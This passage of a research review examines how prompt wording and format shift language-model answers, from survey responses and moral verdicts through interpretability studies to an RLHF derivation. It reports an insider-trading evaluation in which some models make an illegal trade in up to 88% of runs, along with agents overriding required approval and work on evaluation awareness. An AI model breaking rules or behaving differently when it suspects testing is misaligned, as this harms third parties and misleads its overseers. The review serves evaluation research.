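They then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". At temperature 0, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. The resulting shifts on the test's political map were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

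Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and measured the probability they gave each option letter. The models favoured the letter A, and their biases did not resemble those of human respondents. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) also found that models' biases were unlike people's. Once the researchers in the census study averaged over the possible orders of the options, base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, even when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

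Near-random answers undermine the common use of such surveys to identify which social group a model best represents. A model that spreads its answers evenly will most resemble the group whose members are most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained the apparent matches without reference to the training data. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but on average they were still no closer to those of the census population than to uniform guessing.

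Later studies tested other format changes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rephrasing questions as yes/no questions changed answers significantly across models, tasks and languages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests models that stand in for survey respondents. It reverses the order of the options or rewrites a bulleted profile of the respondent as a sentence, then compares the resulting changes in answers with the differences between two sampled runs of the same prompt. It finds that predictions are unstable under both changes and that more capable models are no safer as substitutes for people.

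### Form and framing

Changing a prompt's framing changes its meaning. Presenting a request as hypothetical implies that nobody is about to act on the answer, and assigning a persona specifies whose views to express. A model that answers differently may therefore be responding correctly to what the prompt means. For example, in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models a survey about human nature, knowledge and morality. A one-sentence instruction to be a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more answers than an instruction to be an ordinary tax accountant.

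*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. Four models decided who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers then altered the stories in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its last column gives the percentage of unaltered stories on which three runs did not all agree.

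| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond ordinary run-to-run noise. Their baseline is too generous, however, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability $q$ and another with $p = 1-q$. Three runs fail to agree with probability $3pq$, while a single new run departs from the majority of three with probability $pq(1+4pq)$. The fair baseline is therefore between a third and two thirds of the last column. Surface edits exceed it in every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3. Some of the excess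 may be legitimate, since deleting a sentence can remove something that matters.

Point-of-view edits had a much larger effect, but they also change the framing. A third-person account hides that the person asking is a party to the dispute, and a human adviser might also trust it more or less than a first-person one. Persuasion edits add new claims. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her anxiety. When an edit had him add that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

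The experiment also changed the procedure while keeping the story the same. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model, changed 22.5% of verdicts. This is almost purely a change of form. But the figure is not comparable with the 7.5% average for surface edits, because the 100 stories in this test were split equally among the verdicts, including the rare ones that are least stable.

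A model that resists changes in option order may still be swayed by the user's framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that reversed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous moral choices when the options were swapped. Further training cut that to 6.6%, but the model then accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, an increase that a test of option order alone would have missed.

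### The insider-trading test

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* uses a scenario devised by the AI safety researchers Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. The model is a trading agent for a firm near bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management disapproves of trading on inside information. The test measures whether the model makes the illegal trade.

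Aithos, a research foundation in Amsterdam, wrote 36 formulations that differ in names, punctuation, layout or wording. It ran each formulation 300 times on each of seven models at a temperature of 0.7. Three models each had one formulation under which they never made the trade and another under which they made it in 70% to 88% of runs. With 300 runs, chance moves a rate by only about three points either way, so it cannot explain these gaps. Changing only the firm's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 43% to 88%.

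The full rewrites are less clearly equivalent. In one published example, a merger that will make the stock "skyrocket" becomes an acquisition announced "tomorrow" that should make it "jump significantly". These details could affect how tempting the trade looks. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a follow-up from the same foundation, measures the effect of each type of edit with Cramér's $V$, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was above 0.53 for changes of wording, 0.20 to 0.25 for the firm's name and the formatting, and 0.11 to 0.16 for the other names. The strongest effects thus came from the edits whose equivalence is hardest to guarantee, but edits that plainly carry no information still had a moderate effect.

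Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B never made the insider trade in 27,000 runs. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may reject insider trading however someone describes it, or that they may have learned to refuse this particular scenario, which had been public for some time. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because all the rewrites keep the structure of the original scenario.

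### New dilemmas and later models

For that reason Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios in which either choice is defensible. An agent that monitors a factory can stop a leak without the approval its instructions require. A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. An agent for a financial service can answer a question about data policy directly, although it has been told that giving a link is preferable. Each scenario has five full rewrites and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran nine models on every combination 100 times.

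Their stability score subtracts run-to-run noise, as the decomposition of variance described earlier does. At stakes level $j$, let $s_j^2$ be the variance of the five rates, one per rewrite, and $\bar p_j$ their mean. Then

$$\sigma_j^2 = \max\left(0,\; s_j^2 - \frac{\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)}{100}\right), \qquad S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{0.30}}.$$

The constant 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have, so $S$ is 0 if two rewrites always produce the action and three never do. If the rates at every level are 40%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 60%, half of the variance is noise and $S$ is 0.91.

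The gap between the highest and lowest rates at a single level reached 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4, and it reached at least 46 for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore acted almost every time under one rewrite and almost never under another, whereas an undecided model would have acted about half the time under both.

These gaps are the largest of 15 comparisons per model, and the same models were steady in other comparisons. Claude disclosed the data policy in nearly all runs at every level of stakes, so its 99-point gap must come from one of the other scenarios. Its choices also depended on the facts, since it recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the fee was trivial but 2% of the time when the price was half the customer's pension. Libert and colleagues suggest that language model agents are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment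 can meaningfully apply". Their data fit the milder conclusion that wording and meaning both influence the choice, and that their relative weight depends on the scenario. They report no independent check that the rewrites were equivalent.

Agents with more freedom are also consistent in some ways and sensitive to wording in others. *Read and Ignore* (2026) ran a Llama and a Qwen model in four public-service scenarios under four rewordings of the prompt. Each model kept the same general type of outcome throughout, but the share of Llama's runs that produced any work ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. Each condition had only ten runs, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

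### A test that found no reliable shift

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* found much less sensitivity. Its prompts ask which of two things to deal with first, for example a healthy dog standing in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it. Four models answered 262 of these prompts four times in the original wording and four times in a checked paraphrase. The table gives the percentage of answers that put the person or animal first.

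| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

Every interval includes zero, and so do the intervals for the share of prompts with at least one such answer. The researchers note that other rewordings might still have an effect. The figures are also averages, so increases on some prompts can cancel out decreases on others. The prompts come from 34 groups of related scenes. By a rough calculation from Jev's wide interval, rewording seems to have moved its rate by around 40 points in a typical group, up in some groups and down in others. For DeepSeek the same calculation gives about 10 points, much of which could be noise from having only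 four answers per prompt.

### Why the results differ

The tests of conduct measure different things.

| Scenario | Situations | Versions of each | Runs per version | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 1 | 36 | 300 | Gap between highest and lowest rate |
| Three dilemmas | 3, at five levels | 5 | 100 | Largest gap at one level |
| Person or object first | 262 prompts in 34 groups | 2 | 4 | Change in the average rate |

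The gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of versions, as the spread in accuracy does. A change in the average can be small even when single situations shift a lot, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If rewording shifted each of 34 equally weighted situations by 40 points in a random direction, the average would typically move by only about seven. The large and small results could therefore both be correct even if single situations were equally sensitive in all the tests. The number of runs matters more for the null result than for the large gaps, which are far beyond chance, because four answers per version are too few to show whether the answers to a particular prompt changed.

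Sensitivity depends more on the type of situation than on the age of the model. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 showed no change on insider trading, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had gaps of nearly 100 points on dilemmas with two defensible answers. Insider trading is plainly illegal, and a small nudge has little effect on a settled choice. A nudge that doubles or triples the odds of an action raises a rate of 50% to 67% or 75%, but a rate of 0.1% to only 0.2% or 0.3%. The Reddit verdicts fit this account, because editing a story changed the verdict most easily when the model's verdicts on that story already varied between runs.

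### Consequences for evaluations that use one wording

Alignment evaluations often report how often a model lies, breaks a rule or causes harm in a fixed scenario. If the scenario has one wording, the usual margin of error covers only repeated runs of that wording. No violations in 300 runs normally means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. A tester who chose one of the wordings under which Llama 3.3 never made the illegal trade would have reached that conclusion, even though the model broke the law in 88% of runs under another wording.

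Spreading the same runs over more wordings helps far more than repeating one. With $m$ wordings and $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the average rate is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between wordings and $v$ is the variance of a single run, at most 0.25. Suppose $\sigma$ is 25 points. One wording with 300 runs gives a standard error of about 25 points, and 30 wordings with ten runs each give about five. This assumes that the wordings resemble those the model will meet in use. For serious harms the average may also be the wrong figure, since a single natural wording that reliably triggers the behaviour is enough to cause trouble, so the evaluation should report the worst rates as well.

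Evaluations also need to vary meaning deliberately, because a model that ignored every change to a prompt would look perfectly stable. For *Preference Is Not Permission*, a study of shopping agents, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) wrote 24 paraphrases of the user's standing instruction and eight placebo edits that alter only details such as clause order. They also wrote five instructions that grant increasing freedom, from buying only when certain to buying the best match without asking. The agent should behave the same way across the paraphrases and placebo edits but differently across the five instructions.

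The same separation matters when researchers ask whether a model can tell that it is being tested. They often train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats. But benchmark questions also differ from chats in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varies format and context independently, using tests written as casual conversation and ordinary requests laid out like exam questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the standard probes mainly tracked format, but that probes trained on pairs that separate format from context did recover a signal of the context.

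## Studies of what changes inside the model

If a model picks Mercury in two layouts of the planet question, the layout may have had no effect, or it may have changed the computation without changing the top-ranked option. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the exact probabilities behind the answer, and often the network's intermediate activations. This work therefore relies on open models.

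A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a hidden state, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it to the next layer. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state for the final token of the prompt.

### How much of the format remains

Sclar and colleagues tested whether the prompt's format can be identified from this last vector. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 questions through LLaMA-2-7B in ten formats and trained a classifier to predict the format from the vector. Even with the vector compressed from 4,096 numbers to 100, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task, compared with 10% for random guessing.

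Keeping track of the format is not a fault in itself, because a model has to do so to continue text in the same format. On tasks where two numbers were enough to tell the formats apart, accuracy also tended to vary more between formats. The correlation was 0.42, and 0.56 with five worked examples in the prompt. These correlations account for 18% and 31% of the variance in accuracy spread across tasks, so most of that variance has some other source.

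*From Stories to Features* (2026) finds that format affects some concepts more than others. It extracts a vector for each of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts under several chat formats and measures how much the vector's direction changes between formats. The same 25 pairs were among the most format-sensitive 5% in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. If the three rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap would be less than one pair. Some of the dependence on format therefore comes from something the models share, such as similar training text.

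### Splitting a score into effects of word combinations

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use a four-step method to examine whether a model combines the words of a question in the same way under two templates. One of their example questions is which of these animals does NOT lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles.

1. Treat the 13 words of the question and options as switches, and keep the template fixed.
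2. Blank out every possible subset of the words with a filler token. This gives $2^{13}$, or 8,192, versions. For each version, record the score $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct letter.
3. For every combination of words $S$, compute the effect that appears only when all of them are present:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S').$$

4. Repeat this with the second template and compare the effects.

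For two words, the formula is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Suppose the score is 0 with all words blank, 0.2 with only "lay", 0.3 with only "eggs" and 1.5 with both. The pair has an effect of 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0. Adding this to the words' separate effects, 0.2 and 0.3, gives the full score of 1.5. Qin and colleagues also allow effects that appear when at least one word of a set is present, as when either "terrible" or "awful" marks a review as negative. They divide the score between the two types to make the effects as small as possible overall.

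The analysis rescales the effects so that the largest is 1 and keeps those above 0.1. In one example, a small change to the template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", changes the model's answer from the correct one (dogs) to a wrong one (chickens). The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together, which ties the negation to the right animal, drops from 0.52 to −0.06.

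In the case studies, 60–80% of the important effects were unstable even when the model chose the same option under both templates. An effect counted as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across all questions where the chosen option changed, only 3–7% of the effects were stable.

This result is limited evidence about the model's inner workings. The method uses only output scores and doesn't examine hidden states. By algebra, the effects add up to the score for any function of 13 switches, so their sum doesn't show that the network uses these combinations. The instability does show that the template changed the scores of questions with missing words. Only one of the 8,192 versions is the complete question, and many of the others have too little text to answer. The model's confidence can also change a lot while its chosen option stays the same.

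### Four factors associated with lower sensitivity

To compare models, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each effect by its average size under the two templates,

$$d_S = \frac{|I_S - \hat I_S|}{\tfrac12\left(|I_S| + |\hat I_S|\right)},$$

and average over effects, questions and pairs of templates. The index runs from 0 to 2. "Lay" with "eggs" contributes 0.03, and the four-word combination contributes the full 2. Any change of sign counts as 2, so a drop to −0.06 weighs as much as a complete reversal to −0.52.

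They applied the index to 50 open models with five templates that differed in capitals, colons and the marks after the option letters. Scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. The steadiest model scored 1.27, which would result if every effect changed by a factor of about 4.5. Yet even the much smaller Gemma 2 kept the same verdict on most ARC questions across the templates of Hua and colleagues. The index must therefore measure a great deal of change that doesn't affect the answer, although it tends to be lower in models whose answers are more consistent.

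Four factors went with a lower index:

- **Tuning.** The instruct or chat version scored lower than its base model in 14 of 15 pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the index was 1.47 after tuning and 1.66 before. These pairs cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF.
- **Size.** In the Qwen2.5 series it fell from 1.68 at half a billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. In OLMo-2 it stayed at about 1.63 from 7 to 32 billion.
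- **Dense architecture.** A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Qwen3 4B, which is dense, scored 1.48, and a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active parameters scored 1.58. Qin and colleagues suspect that a new format sends words to different sub-networks.
- **Worked examples.** Most of the improvement came with the first example. However, the published prompts with examples also open with an instruction to reply with one letter, which the zero-shot templates lack. The instruction may deserve part of the credit, since Pecher and colleagues found that spelling out the task reduces sensitivity by itself.

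All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small combinations, those with up to a third of the words. The effects of large combinations were the least stable, and their stability improved little. Qin and colleagues conclude that models learn stable simple patterns much more easily than stable complex ones.

Arithmetic could produce some of this pattern. The formula for a combination of $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores. If a new template shifts each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation $s$, the shift in the effect has standard deviation $2^{k/2}s$, which is $2s$ for two words and $32s$ for ten. Effects of large combinations would then be less stable in any model. With the index near its maximum of 2, a moderate improvement would also hardly show.

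### A bound from the distance between hidden states

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, work with the hidden states directly. They treat the layers above a chosen point as a function that takes a hidden state $h$ and returns the log probability of the correct answer's token $y$. Let two equivalent prompts have the states $h_0$ and $h_1$, with $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near $h_0$ by a straight line:

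$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ records how fast the log probability changes with each number in the state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

Two prompts must therefore give nearly the same probability if their states are close together or if the function is nearly flat. When the bound is large, the probabilities can differ but may still be similar. For example, with a gradient of (0.1, 0) and a shift of (0, 70), the bound is 7, but the predicted change is zero because the shift is at right angles to the gradient.

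Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most four billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, whose middle layers bring images of the same class closer together.

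The comparison is uneven because only the image vectors were scaled to length one, which caps the distance between them at 2. A distance of 70 shows that the language model vectors were not scaled this way. If those vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same. A growing distance also makes the straight-line approximation less reliable, because it assumes that the states are close together.

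A further test compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, the average difference in correctness between pairs of templates. The two rose together within each model family, but each family had only two or three models. Typos moved the hidden states most, followed by errors in spacing, casing and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Claude's losses in Brittlebench followed a similar order.

In the most persuasive test, a causal one, Liu and Chu overwrote one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability on ARC was 2.49 before the overwrite, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way up the model, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73, a factor of about two, at three quarters. The gap shrank in all 11 models. Some reduction was inevitable,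 because the model computes its output from these states and an overwrite at the very top would remove the gap entirely. The experiment confirms that the difference travels through the hidden states but does not show why training produced it.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the correct token's raw score than the question did, in nine of the 11 models. A template can have this effect without changing the model's answer, by raising or lowering the scores of all the letters together. For example, some of their templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation.

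### Signals of truth in unfamiliar text

A format might affect only how a model expresses what it knows, or it might disrupt the model's access to that knowledge. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for disrupted access in ten open models. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the models' hidden states, and measured success by the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 0.96.

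They then added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used the model's perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big),$$

which is high when the model finds the $N$ tokens of a text hard to predict. As perplexity rose, the AUC fell. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version, so the fall doesn't just mean that an old probe failed on new text. The signal also weakened at least as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. They conclude that unstable knowledge probably contributes to unstable test scores.

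Larger models were not consistently more robust. With one kind of probe, performance dropped the most for Llama 3.1 70B and barely dropped for Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers instead asked the models whether a statement was correct, larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

Unfamiliarity cannot be the full explanation, because translation damaged the signal without raising perplexity. The study may also overstate the loss, because Haller and colleagues chose each model's best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process an altered statement, the signal could be intact in a later layer.

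### Shared parts that respond with different strength

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap in how models process different prompts. They compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"), a much larger change than a new separator. They studied attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another, and translated each head's output into the words it most resembled. One head in Llama 3.1 8B yielded "cities" for both prompts, which names the task rather than the answer. Across 17 simple tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of such heads on average.

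Prompts that led to wrong answers activated these heads more weakly. When Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' activity in failed prompts with an amplified average from successful ones, the model answered some of them correctly. Other prompts activated a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model named the car's country instead of its maker. This prompt is ambiguous, though, because the missile's maker and its country are the same.

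On this account, a format can lower accuracy by triggering the model's method of solving the task too weakly, even though the method itself is intact. The account is partial, since the heads explained between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task, and all 17 tasks have names of one or two words.

### Where the measures disagree

Two prompts can look similar in one part of a model and different in another. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on function vectors, which are internal representations of a task, found that the model uses mostly different attention heads for instructions than for examples.

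The effect of tuning also depends on the measure. By the interaction index, tuned models were steadier in 14 of 15 pairs. Qin and colleagues also measured how far a new template moved the last hidden state in the same pairs. The tuned model's state moved less in nine pairs by distance and in seven by angle, about what chance would produce. They take this to mean that hidden states are too coarse a measure. The result also counts against Liu and Chu's view that this distance is the main driver of sensitivity. If tuned models are steadier, a smaller distance is not the general reason. Comparing the models' answers is a more direct test of whether tuned models are steadier.

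Apart from the experiments that overwrite hidden states or amplify attention heads, the evidence is correlational. Most of it comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters and from multiple-choice questions or short statements. Most measurements also stop at the first token of the reply. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens could start from very different states in two formats and still reach the same answer, or start from similar states that diverge later.

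## What helpfulness and faithfulness objectives lead one to expect

Whether a model should react to the form of a prompt depends on what its developers trained it to do. A base model is trained to predict text, so it should take form into account. For an assistant that is supposed to respond to what people mean, most reactions to form are errors. The standard mathematics of RLHF suggests that RLHF removes only some of these errors.

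### Form as evidence about a document

A base model has to guess how a document continues, and its layout is evidence of what kind of document it is. A question with numbered options, tidy capitals and a line for the answer probably comes from an exam paper or a study guide. The same question in lower case, with two typos and a row of question marks, probably comes from an internet forum. If forum replies are wrong more often, a good predictor should give the right answer a lower probability there. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $d$ for the kind of document,

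$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, d).$$

Suppose the question is about a popular myth, which study guides correct 95% of the time and forum threads 40% of the time. If the layout makes the text 80% likely to be a study guide and 20% likely to be a forum thread, the right answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the layout makes a study guide 10% likely, that probability falls to 0.46, and the myth becomes the more probable answer. The model has the same information about the myth in both cases, and each prediction is correct for its layout.

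This argument explains only part of the sensitivity that researchers have measured in base models. A dash in place of a colon is hardly any evidence about the author. If the models' reactions were all correct predictions, models trained on similar text should do well in the same formats, but Sclar and colleagues found that formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Much of the dependence on separators is therefore probably error.

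### What developers ask for instead

Ouyang and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in 2022, argued that predicting text from the web is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* later presented the first draft of the company's guidelines for model behaviour, which included the objective of helping users achieve their goals by following instructions and giving helpful responses.

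In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it now wants models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand human intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage warning that a model will fail in cases its users did not foresee if it follows instructions only literally, but will substitute its own judgment for theirs if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

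Anthropic gives similar guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and which it uses in training. The document says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The model should look for the most plausible interpretation, respect unstated preferences, such as staying in the same programming language, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

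Parts of both documents come close to requiring that a model's behavior not depend on the form of a prompt. Askell and colleagues list, as one possible failure, a model misjudging a request as harmful because of superficial features. OpenAI's text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task shows signs of being an evaluation. An exam-like layout can be such a sign, so it should not make a model less careful.

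A person who types a dash instead of a colon in an ordinary request wants the same thing, so a model that looks for the most plausible interpretation should arrive at the same one both times. This holds when one interpretation is much more plausible than the others. When two are nearly equal, a small change in form can change which one the model chooses, even if it is trying to find the intended meaning. Both companies want the model to ask for clarification in such cases, and OpenAI also wants it to cover several interpretations where it can, but a multiple-choice test allows neither. Form is most likely to make a difference in hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's text have obvious answers, and so do not teach a model what to do in those cases.

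These documents are evidence of what the developers are aiming for. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described.

### Intent, literal words and source texts

Faithfulness to intent differs from following the literal words of a request and from staying true to a source text. If someone asks a model to translate "The meeting is on Tusday" into French, faithfulness to intent calls for "mardi", because the writer plainly meant Tuesday. A strictly literal model might leave "Tusday" unchanged, since it isn't an English word. Faithfulness to the source means preserving what the sentence asserts, so the translation must say Tuesday even if the model has seen a calendar that puts the meeting on Wednesday.

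A model faithful to the user's intent should give the same translation whether or not the prompt contains a typo. A literal model would be more sensitive to form, because it would treat every character as part of the instruction. If the aim is faithfulness to a source, the right response to a typo depends on the task. For example, a model should keep the typo when the user wants an exact quotation. In Brittlebench, some models copied damaged code into their programs, which was faithful to the source but didn't serve users who wanted working code.

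### What the standard RLHF objective implies

A developer cannot train on intent directly. RLHF uses the reward model's score instead, and it also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point. This starting point, the reference model, is normally the model after instruction tuning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective, which in slightly different notation is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

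$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The ideal trained model thus multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we compare two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

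$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of $a$ over $b$, which is positive when the model assigns $a$ the higher probability. Training adds the reward margin, divided by $\beta$, to the reference model's log-odds.

If the same question is asked in two formats and the reward model ignores format, training adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the gap between them does not change. The two formats yield the same answer only if that amount is large enough to put both log-odds on the same side of zero. The table starts from a reference model with log-odds of +0.5 in one format and −1.5 in the other.

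| Amount added | Log-odds, format 1 | Log-odds, format 2 | Probability of $a$, format 1 | Probability of $a$, format 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 62% | 18% |
| 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 3 | +3.5 | +1.5 | 97% | 82% |

Adding 1 to the log-odds of $a$ makes it more likely in both formats, but $a$ is still the more likely answer in only one of them. Adding 3 makes $a$ more likely than $b$ in both, so greedy decoding would give the same answer each time, although a model that samples would still give $b$ 18% of the time in the second format and 3% in the first. The difference in log-odds between the formats is the same in every row, so a researcher who measured sensitivity that way would find no improvement, even though the number of changed answers under greedy decoding falls to zero in the last row.

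The derivation therefore predicts stable answers where one response is clearly better and unstable answers on contested questions. How clear the advantage has to be depends on $\beta$. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

To stabilise the example on $a$, training has to add more than 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, this takes a margin above 1.5, meaning people prefer $a$ in more than about 82% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin above 0.15 is enough, so people need to prefer $a$ in only about 54% of comparisons.

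The advantage also has to show up in the reward model's scores. A graduate-level science question has one right option, but if the reward model can't distinguish it from the wrong ones, the margin is close to zero and the question behaves like a contested one.

This prediction fits the earlier experiments, where models answered consistently about insider trading but inconsistently on dilemmas with two defensible answers. But this is weak evidence that RLHF caused the pattern. A reference model that already strongly favours one answer is stable without any reward, so isolating the effect of RLHF requires comparing models before and after it.

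The derivation also rests on idealised assumptions. Real training stops before the optimum and covers a limited set of prompts and formats. A network uses the same weights for every format, so training in one format affects the others, and the gap between formats could be smaller or larger than the formula predicts. The formula also describes only training after instruction tuning, which may already have narrowed the base model's gap.

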